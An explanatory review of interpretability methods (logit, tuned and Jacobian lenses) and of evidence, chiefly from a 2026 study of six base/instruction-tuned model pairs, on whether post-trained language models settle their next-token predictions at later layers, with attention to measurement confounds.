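# Does alignment training make language models decide later, and why would it matter?

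## What does it mean for a language model to decide at a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece. Researchers can also read a provisional prediction from the layers in between and find the layer where it stops changing. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) compared six pairs of open models and reported that predictions stop changing at a later layer in models tuned to follow instructions than in the raw models they came from. It is still unsettled whether the finding holds up and whether the training that makes models helpful and harmless is responsible for it.

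Here, a language model "decides" at the layer where its next-token prediction stops changing. The word doesn't imply deliberation. "Later" means at a higher layer in the computation of a single token, not further into the reply.

### From text to a prediction

The pieces are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Its largest version turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every token position has its own, and every layer reads it and adds something to it:

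$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Attention moves information between positions, which is how the vector at the last word of "The capital of Australia is" gets information about Australia. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer $L$ comes the output step. A normalisation rescales the vector, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts it into one score per vocabulary token (the scores are the logits), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

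$$p_L = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\big)$$

The software picks a token from $p_L$, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again for the next one.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since many web pages do. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on example conversations whose answers have the desired form. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model as a reference to limit how far the trained model moves from it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems that a program can check, such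 as sums or coding tests, and makes the successful attempts more probable.

Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Developers mix it with the other parts, so outsiders can rarely use an instruction-tuned model (a chat model made by post-training a base model) to study alignment training alone. Post-training normally changes a model's weights but not its architecture. The tuned model has the same number of layers and the same vector width as its base model, so it makes sense to compare the two layer by layer.

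### Reading the middle of the stack

The simplest way to read an intermediate layer is to pretend that it is the last one. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the vector from the middle of GPT-2, applied the model's own output step to it, and found that the resulting words mostly made sense. This is the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

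Predictions read from the earlier layers were usually wrong but often plausible. One test passage contained the words "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model". After the fragment "aut", the leading prediction in the middle layers was "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor"), and it changed to the correct "oregressive" only in later layers.

This need not work, because a network could rotate its vector arbitrarily at each layer and still compute the same output, leaving the middle layers unreadable. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a layer can easily leave what is already there unchanged. The usual training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

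The logit lens shows what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus whatever the remaining layers add, and that the logit lens sets all those additions to zero. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, describes this as forcing the model to commit before processing is complete, and warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

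Zero is a poor approximation of what the missing layers add. Later layers may add something far from zero on average, and the way the vector encodes information gradually changes with depth. As a result, the logit lens systematically gives some vocabulary items more probability than the final layer does, even averaged over a great deal of text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias at about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a very small and a large model from one family, differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token repeated.

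Their correction, the tuned lens, inserts a small learned adjustment before the output step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the vector from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer, and the constant $b_\ell$ replaces the zero with a learned value for what later layers typically add. Each layer gets its own pair. To train them, one freezes the model, runs text through it, and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p_L$. Closeness here means a small KL divergence,

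$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p_L(v)\,\ln\frac{p_L(v)}{q_\ell(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. The target is the model's own output and not the word that really came next, which removes the incentive for the lens to learn things that the model has not.

The tuned lens has much lower bias than the logit lens, and it carries over to post-trained models better than one might expect. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on the base model LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The two lenses decoded Vicuna's hidden states about equally well on a dataset of assistant conversations, and the LLaMA lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text. In this pair, at least, fine-tuning mostly preserved the coordinates of the middle layers.

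Claims about depth depend heavily on the choice of lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the raw lens decoded the middle layers with about 5 to 8 per cent accuracy, while a learned lens reached 30 to 36 per cent. The learned lens also made the relevant computation visible roughly six layers earlier, although the computation itself had not moved. A statement that a model decides at layer 20 is therefore always relative to the instrument used, and these instruments have other confounds.

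### One prompt, layer by layer

Suppose a 32-layer model receives "The capital of Australia is". The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| After layer | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "the" | All other tokens together | KL divergence to the final layer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
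| 28 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 32 (final) | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |

At layer 4 the top token is "the", which could follow almost anything. At layer 16 it is "Sydney". By layer 22 it is "Canberra", and it stays "Canberra" from there, assuming it doesn't change in the layers the table skips. In this report, a model has *committed* once its top token matches its final choice and no longer changes, so here the model has committed by layer 22.

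At layer 22 the model has not yet *settled*, meaning that its whole distribution is not yet close to the final one. It still gives "Sydney" ten times its final probability. The last column shows the KL divergence from each layer's distribution to the final one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L)$, which Zhou calls the convergence gap. If we count anything under 0.3 nats as close enough, the model settles by layer 28. This threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would make the settling layer later.

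Commitment usually comes first, as in the table, but not always. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44 one layer before the end and 0.44 and 0.46 after the last layer, with everything else unchanged. The top token changes at the last layer, although the distribution moves by less than a thousandth of a nat. Two studies of the same model can therefore differ on when it decides, without either being wrong, if one tracks the top token and the other tracks the full distribution.

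### How predictions form with depth

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture of real trajectories. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In the first experiment, they fed in Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token at every layer.

In early layers, that token is usually a very common one. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of top tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80 per cent of these early candidates. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

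"Guess" may be too strong a word for what happens in the early layers. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, so when a vector carries almost no information about the context, the lens does best by returning overall word frequencies. The common words at layer 1 could simply reflect that lack of information, since the plain logit lens shows mostly rare tokens at the same depth. To check whether the lens was causing the result, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with the weight of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the top prediction in early layers far more often than other words with a similar training weight. This is evidence against a quirk of the training procedure, but it leaves open whether later layers use the early candidates.

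When the model's eventual output was a determiner such as "the" or "a", that token first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first got there closer to layer 20. A token can lose its place after first reaching the top, but the ordering was the same for the last time a token crossed into the top ranks, which is a closer measure of commitment. The average layer at which a model commits therefore depends heavily on what it is writing, and a model will appear to commit earlier on text with many small grammatical words.

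The layer at which a token emerges also depends on its position in the answer. When the models answered factual questions correctly, one-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. In answers of several tokens, the first token emerged at about layer 25 in both models, and the rest emerged at much earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, for example, the tokens emerged at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Once the model has written "New", "York" is easy to predict. In wrong answers, the first token still tended to emerge at a later layer than the tokens after it, but longer answers no longer needed more layers than short ones.

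The same reasoning applies to chat model behaviours such as refusal. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is around ten tokens, and each has its own pass through the layers and settles at its own point, so there is no single layer at which a model decides to refuse. These experiments did not test refusals, but if refusals resemble factual answers, the first token would settle late and most of the others early.

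For multiple-choice questions, lens readings suggested that the first half of the stack brings the permitted answers, A to D, to the top of the ranking, and that the second half selects among them. Gupta and colleagues tested this without relying on a lens. They took the vector from a layer of a run on a sentiment task, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", and pasted it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. This made little difference in early layers, where the model still answered with a letter, but past the transition it made the model answer "positive" or "negative" to a question unrelated to sentiment.

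The layer at which a prediction settles may not show how hard the token was to predict. *interpreting GPT* gives GPT-2 a sentence beginning "Sometimes, when people say plasma", followed by a second that repeats the phrase up to the word "say". The model correctly predicts "plasma" again, but the word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers, even though copying a word from earlier in the text seems easy. A tuned lens might have found it sooner.

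Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed a more general account of what the layers do. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and found that the damaged models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. The middle layers were the most forgiving, while losing the first was catastrophic. From this and other measurements they hypothesised four stages:

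1. *Detokenization.* The earliest layers attend mostly to nearby tokens and join fragments into words and names.
2. *Feature engineering.* Up to about the midpoint, the model builds up information about the context, with very little visible progress towards a next token.
3. *Prediction ensembling.* In the second half, MLP neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85 per cent of depth, and the distance to the final distribution falls quickly.
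4. *Residual sharpening.* In the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them. In some Pythia models the distribution becomes less certain at this point, as if the layers were trimming overconfidence.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the stages are fuzzy. The stages also describe averages over many tokens, and a model may process any one token differently. A model's "effective depth", the number of layers it actually needs, is a separate question.

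The lack of progress in the second stage was measured with the logit lens, and the stage looks different through a better instrument, the tuned lens. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. These lenses ranked the eventual token first at 20 to 33 per cent of positions after layer 1, and at about 56 per cent in the long middle phase. In that phase, the logit lens ranked it first at only 3 to 10 per cent of positions, and it reached 30 to 50 per cent only in the last fifth or so of the layers. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that much of the information behind a prediction is present well before the output step can read it, and that the last layers largely convert it into a form that step can read.

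Middle layers also carry much besides a prediction of the next token. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses a different lens, designed to show which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce now or at any later point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" in the middle layers and switched to the upcoming token only in the final few layers.

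A finding that post-trained models settle later could therefore mean that the information that fixes the next token arrives at a higher layer. It could also mean that the information arrives at the same layer as before, but its conversion into a readable prediction starts later or takes longer. These two explanations are hard to tell apart from a lens reading alone.

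## How is the moment of decision measured, and what can mislead the measure?

A lens gives one probability distribution per layer. To say when a model decides, a researcher has to reduce these few dozen distributions to one or two numbers, and the usual methods can give different answers for the same computation. Most of them compare each layer's distribution with the model's final output. This is a problem when the two models being compared differ in how confident their final outputs are, as a base model and its chat version usually do.

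### Measures that look back from the final output

The convergence gap, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L)$, compares a layer's whole distribution with the final one. It weights each token's contribution by the layer's own probability, so it grows fastest when the layer gives substantial probability to tokens that have almost none in the final output. The reverse order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell)$, grows when the layer gives little probability to tokens that are likely in the final output. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which applies lenses to models of protein sequences, uses the reverse order, as does the training of the tuned lens. The two orders give different values for the same pair of distributions, so gaps from papers that use different orders are not directly comparable.

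Prediction depth looks only at the top token. It is the first layer from which that token never changes again:

$$\mathrm{PD} = \min\{\ell : \arg\max p_k = \arg\max p_L \ \text{for all } k \ge \ell\}.$$

Prediction depth is the layer at which a model commits to its answer. Baldock and colleagues introduced the measure in 2021 to describe how hard an image is for a classifier. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied it to five language models answering multiple-choice questions. The models committed later on questions they got wrong in almost every combination of model and dataset, but the correlations were weak, mostly below 0.3. This suggests that prediction depth tracks difficulty only weakly in these models, so a gap in accuracy between two models should shift their prediction depths only a little. Near-ties between tokens, as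 in the earlier example, also add noise to the measure.

Threshold rules pick a layer off a curve. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, plotted two such curves for Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems. One was the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output. The other was the overlap between their five top tokens,

$$O_\ell = \tfrac{1}{5}\,\big|\,\mathrm{Top5}(p_\ell) \cap \mathrm{Top5}(p_L)\,\big|.$$

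Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used the curves to define "effective depth" as the layer where the KL divergence drops below half its maximum or, alternatively, where the overlap first exceeds 0.3.

Both cut-offs are conventions. The first also depends on the curve's highest point, which tends to lie in the early layers, where the raw lens is least reliable. Suppose two models' curves peak at 12 nats and cross 6 nats at the same layer. The first cut-off gives both models the same effective depth, even if at layer 25 one curve still has 2 nats to fall and the other has 1. It therefore misses any change confined to the last layers, where a post-training delay would most plausibly occur.

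The rule can also fail outright. For one 28-layer reasoning model, it put the effective depth at layer 20 on a test of everyday language understanding, layer 24 on competition maths and layer 1 on school maths. The overlap rule gave 23 or 24 on all three. An early spike in the KL curve probably explains the layer 1 result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens-based measures are somewhat unstable.

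Two further quantities describe how sharp a distribution is. Entropy is high when the probability is spread out, and the logit margin is the lead of the highest-scoring token over the runner-up:

$$H(p_\ell) = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\ln p_\ell(v), \qquad m_\ell = z_\ell^{(1)} - z_\ell^{(2)}.$$

Neither measure shows whether a layer's prediction is close to the final answer, since a layer can assign very high probability to a token that later layers give low probability. Both are more useful at the last layer, where they describe the model's final prediction.

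### Measures that only count movement

One can also ignore the destination and ask how much the prediction is still moving. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between neighbouring layers does this for the whole distribution. With $\bar p$ as the average of the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_\ell, p_{\ell+1}) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell\,\|\,\bar p) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\ell+1}\,\|\,\bar p).$$

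It is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate an average. The counterpart for the top token is the number of times it still changes after layer $\ell$:

$$F_\ell = \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max p_k \ne \arg\max p_{k+1}\big].$$

Zhou calls both checks "endpoint-free", but they still depend on the lens. Movement between layers also varies widely between models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied the logit lens to 50 models and found a median KL divergence between adjacent layers of 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13. Models of the same type had similar profiles. A movement score therefore means little on its own and is best compared between a base model and its own descendant.

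### The same layer can look more or less settled

Two models with a two-token vocabulary could both give the tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) at some layer, yet one could end at (0.7, 0.3) and the other at (0.95, 0.05).

| Quantity (nats, except the margin) | Final output (0.7, 0.3) | Final output (0.95, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, layer to final | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| KL divergence, final to layer | 0.08 | 0.49 |
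| Jensen-Shannon divergence, layer and final | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Entropy of the final output | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Logit margin of the final output | 0.85 | 2.94 |

The layer is identical in both columns, yet the convergence gap is more than nine times as large for the second model. Reversing the KL divergence or switching to Jensen-Shannon shrinks the contrast without removing it. The Jensen-Shannon row also shows why "endpoint-free" measures can still have this problem. If a model ends at a sharper distribution, its layers have to cover a greater total distance to reach it.

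This matters because post-training tends to sharpen a model's outputs. Multiplying both logits by about 3.5 turns (0.7, 0.3) into (0.95, 0.05) and leaves an even split unchanged. Post-training that only multiplied every logit by 3.5 would therefore produce the whole contrast in the table without changing the ranking of tokens at any layer.

That distortion does not affect prediction depth or the count of later changes, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest. If anything, these two measures should make base models seem to decide later, because a flatter model has more near-ties that small late adjustments can overturn.

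### Matching the endpoints

The remedy is to compare only predictions where the two models end up equally confident. Suppose, as an invented example, that in both models the late gap is 0.5 nats for tokens with an uncertain final output and 1.5 nats for tokens with a confident one. If 20 per cent of the base model's tokens have confident outputs, against 70 per cent of the tuned model's, the average gaps are 0.7 and 1.2 nats. The tuned model then seems to settle later by half a nat, even though the two models have the same gap within each group.

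Zhou matches the models' predictions on three properties of the final output: the probability of the top token, the entropy and the margin. He calls the method CEM, which normally stands for coarsened exact matching. In that method, the researcher divides each property into bins and sorts every prediction into a cell (say, high confidence, low entropy, wide margin). The researcher then discards cells that contain predictions from only one model, and reweights the rest so that both models count equally in each cell, before comparing the late gaps.

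Two diagnostics show whether the matching worked. Retention is the share of predictions that matching keeps, and in the main comparison it was never below 79.6 per cent. Balance is the remaining difference between the two groups' average endpoints, in standard deviations, and its worst value was 0.057, which is small. In a separate test on identical text, matching cut the difference between tuned and base models from 1.18 to 0.55 nats, so an unmatched gap can evidently overstate a delay by a factor of two.

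Two distributions can match on all three properties and still rank entirely different words. Matching can also pair different kinds of tokens, because a base model may be confident mainly about grammatical words and repeated phrases, while its chat version is also confident about the content of an answer. A "the" from one model could then be compared with a noun from the other, and Gupta and colleagues found that these emerge at very different depths. A safer design matches endpoints and also compares the models at the same positions in the same text.

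### How far the lenses can be trusted

The raw logit lens works much better on some model families than on others, so success on one family is weak evidence that it will work on the next. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21 on a sample passage. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, it often just repeated the input. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly uneven results for DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by contrasting the final prediction with an earlier one read through the logit lens. DoLa helped the original Llama 7B considerably. On a truthfulness test with three scores, it made no difference for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, and it lowered two of the scores for Qwen 2 7B. In the models whose layers were plotted, correct and incorrect answers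 began to gain probability at the same layer, which left little for DoLa to contrast.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that the raw lens's accuracy collapsed at the final layer of some models. On geography questions in a Qwen model, it fell to 0.2 per cent, while a tuned lens scored 57.6 per cent at the same layer. Billa attributes this to a mismatch in normalisation, although the tuned lens did not repair the drop on Gemma. By definition, the raw reading after the last layer should equal the model's output. Checking that the gap between the two is exactly zero is a simple test that the code extracts and normalises the vectors correctly.

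The tuned lens handles awkward families better, but it has to be trained, and any error in the fit ends up in the measured gap. If the chat model's lens is 0.3 nats worse at late layers than the base model's, the chat model will look 0.3 nats less settled. This could easily happen, since lenses are usually trained on the kind of web text that base models learn from, while chat models are mostly used in formatted conversations. The LLaMA and Vicuna comparison by Belrose and colleagues is reassuring for that pair. For any other, one would want to measure each lens's error on held-out text of the kind under study and repeat the analysis with the two lenses swapped.

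Early layers pose a separate problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and the lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from its learned constant, which is the same for every input. An early gap measured with the tuned lens is therefore close to the distance between an average prediction and the final one, so it mostly reflects how unusual or how sharp the final prediction is.

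The better lens depends on the question, as Billa showed in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. The task was to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a particular answer. Billa tried steering at every layer to find where it had the largest effect, then checked whether each lens's most accurate layer would have been a good choice.

| Type of question | Best layer | Raw lens: layer chosen and share of best effect | Tuned lens: layer chosen and share of best effect |
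|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The raw lens did best on four of the five types. The proposed explanation is that a steering vector has to pass through the model's own output step, which the raw lens also applies, whereas the tuned lens adds a correction that the model doesn't contain. Billa prefers the tuned lens for finding when information first appears, which detected answers two to five layers earlier. The test covered only one model and five kinds of short question, but the results are a good reason to report both readings.

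### What the Jacobian lens changes

The lens that Anthropic applied to Claude's counting is called the Jacobian lens. It replaces the tuned lens's training with a measurement of cause and effect. If one nudges the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones shift slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of those shifts, and the lens uses its average over positions and a thousand prompts:

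$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. It can pick up words that the model may use further on because it includes the later positions.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* casts doubt on early readings from the tuned lens. On a question that required the model to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model's layers. According to the paper, the tuned lens infers what kind of token is coming and outputs the most likely one of that kind. If so, a prediction can look settled before the model has done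 the intermediate step the answer depends on.

The Jacobian lens is poorly suited to measuring settling, though. Of the three lenses, it was the worst at predicting the model's own output, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens in most layers. Its developers consider this a strength because they built it to expose intermediate content. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls it "a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens", which may well be true for finding concepts but not for measuring when a model decides.

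In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small independent test, the Jacobian lens recovered the next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This agrees with Anthropic's own result. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, which it should be good at recovering. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 models, and the test used few prompts, so these results are weak evidence about larger models.

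In the same post, a simplified version of the Jacobian lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers, but across 60 prompts it had produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Filler can also mislead rules based on top tokens. Common tokens rank fairly high in almost any prediction, so two lists of five top tokens can overlap before a layer has computed anything specific to the context.

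### Different prompts and different texts

Chat models normally receive text in a template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models normally receive plain text. If each model gets its usual format, a difference between them may come from the format rather than the weights. In one of Zhou's tests, removing the template roughly halved the difference. He argues that the template is part of the product and belongs in the main comparison, which is reasonable for studying how released chat models behave in use. The comparison without the template is more informative about what training did to the weights, although it gives the chat model input in an unfamiliar format. Both results are needed to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the weights.

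The base and tuned models also produce different texts when they write freely. In Zhou's data, Mistral 7B's base model generated 1.38 million tokens and its tuned version 0.50 million, while for Qwen 3 4B the tuned version wrote more. Settling depth depends on what a model is writing, so the difference in text alone can change the average depth. Replay fixes this by giving both models the same text. One model writes a continuation, then the researcher feeds those exact tokens through both models and records each layer's prediction.

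The result of a replay can depend on which model wrote the text. A chat model's answer is familiar to the chat model and somewhat unfamiliar to its base model, and the reverse is true of the base model's text. Zhou replayed both kinds of text, and before matching, the difference was about half as large on text written by the base models as on text written by the chat models.

The "base" model may also have had some instruction training already. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) pushed models along an internal direction linked to rhetorical style and measured how far their outputs moved. In Gemma-2, the instruction-tuned models responded several times as strongly as the base models. In Qwen-2.5, the two responded nearly equally, which the paper attributes to instruction data in the pretraining mix. Comparing a pair like that could therefore show little difference in when the models settle.

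### What a convincing comparison must control

A good study would start from pairs of base and aligned models whose training history is public, so that "base" has a definite meaning. It would run the same tokens through both models, using text written by each, with and without the chat template. It would take a raw and a tuned reading at each layer and report how well each model's tuned lens fits. It would then compare the late gap at matched endpoints and count the later changes in the top token, a number that simple sharpening cannot alter.

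Tokens from the same reply resemble each other, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent observations. The error bars should therefore come from resampling whole prompts, as Zhou does where he has the data. Results should also be reported for each model pair, because an average over six families can hide one that shows no effect. The most persuasive result would be a delay that appears under both lenses and on both models' texts, and that remains after endpoint matching in each condition.

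## Do instruction-tuned models settle later than their base models?

Instruction-tuned models settle later than their base models in every comparison Zhou ran on text that a chat model wrote. The delay shrinks when he removes the chat template, and shrinks again when he compares only predictions that end up equally confident, but it doesn't disappear. On text that a base model wrote, the delay nearly disappears. The case for a general delay depends largely on how one explains this difference.

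### Six pairs and their curves

The study covers six open base models, each paired with its developer's instruction-tuned version. Five pairs are dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights of a layer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through six of 64 MLPs and two more process every token. The recipes in the table come from yifan1207's *First-Divergence Factorial Diffing for Post-Trained Language Models*, Zhou's own code repository.

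| Pair | Layers | Tokens read, base model | Tokens read, tuned model | Post-training of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 1,274,000 | 810,000 | Distillation, supervised, preference and rule-based stages |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 518,000 | 499,000 | Repeated supervised and preference training |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | 482,000 | 637,000 | Several supervised stages, then reinforcement learning |
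| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1,380,000 | 501,000 | Not specified |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 370,000 | 167,000 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 185,000 | 164,000 | Supervised fine-tuning only |

Zhou gave the base models plain text and the tuned models text in their chat template, the usual input for each. He then used a tuned lens to measure the convergence gap at every layer and averaged it over tokens, producing a curve for each model that ends at zero. The curves use about seven million token positions in total. In all six pairs, the tuned model's curve stays above the base model's through much of the network, including the late layers.

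A higher curve doesn't correspond to a fixed number of layers, because the delay also depends on the curve's slope. In the invented example about the capital of Australia, the gap fell by roughly 0.09 nats per layer between layers 22 and 28, so an extra 0.2 nats would have meant settling about two layers later. On a steeper curve, the same 0.2 nats could mean a delay of less than one layer. Zhou states his main results in nats and treats commitment thresholds only as summaries of the same curves, so he doesn't quantify the delay in layers.

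The curves are also the least controlled part of the study. Zhou writes that all his comparisons use matched token histories, but the token counts differ between the two models in every pair, so the curves must rest at least partly on text that each model generated itself. They mix differences in weights, input format, text and final confidence, which Zhou tries to separate in the rest of his observational work.

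### Equal confidence at the end

Sharper outputs alone can widen the late gap, so the comparison first has to account for final confidence. The first two rows below compare late gaps after endpoint matching, and the other two measure only how much the prediction still changes.

| Check | Tuned minus base | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Late gap at matched endpoints, raw lens | +0.425 nats | 0.356 to 0.493 |
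| Late gap at matched endpoints, tuned lens | +0.762 nats | 0.709 to 0.814 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance between neighbouring layers | +0.052 | 0.048 to 0.057 |
| Later changes of the top token | +0.203 changes | 0.190 to 0.215 |

The first two figures can be read as ratios, because the convergence gap is the average logarithm of the probability a layer gives a token divided by the probability the final output gives it, weighted towards the tokens the layer rates most likely. An extra 0.425 nats multiplies the typical ratio by about 1.5, and an extra 0.762 nats by about 2.1. These are sizeable differences between two models whose final predictions are equally confident.

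The tuned lens gives nearly twice the difference that the raw lens does. It may be detecting more of a real delay because it is more accurate, or it may fit the instruction-tuned models worse than their base models, which would also increase the difference. Zhou reports no fit errors that could distinguish these explanations. The raw lens has no fitted parts, so its difference of +0.425 is safer to rely on, although the raw lens works poorly on some model families.

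For the two movement checks, Zhou fed identical text to both models. The Jensen-Shannon difference is small compared with 0.69, the maximum for a single pair of neighbouring layers, and a sharper endpoint could account for some of it. The count of later changes is more informative because sharpening alone cannot raise it. Over every five tokens, the tuned model's top token changes about one more time than the base model's.

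But Zhou reports the difference in this count without the totals, so an extra 0.2 changes could be a large relative increase or a slight one. He also doesn't specify which model wrote the shared text. According to yifan1207, the tuned models got their chat template and the base models got plain prompts in all the main observational analyses, so the extra changes could come from the template as well as the weights. There is no count for tuned models without the template.

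All four numbers are also pooled across pairs. The curves show each pair separately, but the tables don't break down the matched gaps or the movement checks by pair, so they don't show whether the effect is similar across families or comes mostly from one or two.

### The same text, with and without the template

The replay test deals with the text and the template together. Zhou had each tuned model write one continuation per prompt, using its template. He fed exactly those tokens through three set-ups: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with its template, and the tuned model with a plain prompt. He ran this test on the four dense pairs with complete replay records, then repeated it with continuations from the base models.

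Every cell in the table is a difference in the late gap, in nats, with its bootstrap interval.

| Who wrote the text | Comparison | Same positions, endpoints unmatched | Endpoints matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | Tuned with template minus base | +1.181 (1.153 to 1.211) | +0.548 (0.502 to 0.594) |
| Tuned model | Tuned without template minus base | +0.549 (0.531 to 0.568) | +0.202 (0.158 to 0.247) |
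| Tuned model | Tuned with template minus tuned without | +0.632 (0.611 to 0.654) | +0.357 (0.306 to 0.411) |
| Base model | Tuned with template minus base | +0.610 (0.135 to 1.079) | +0.025 (−0.183 to 0.233) |
| Base model | Tuned without template minus base | +0.429 (0.155 to 0.639) | +0.012 (−0.040 to 0.064) |
| Base model | Tuned with template minus tuned without | +0.181 (−0.105 to 0.467) | −0.106 (−0.274 to 0.111) |

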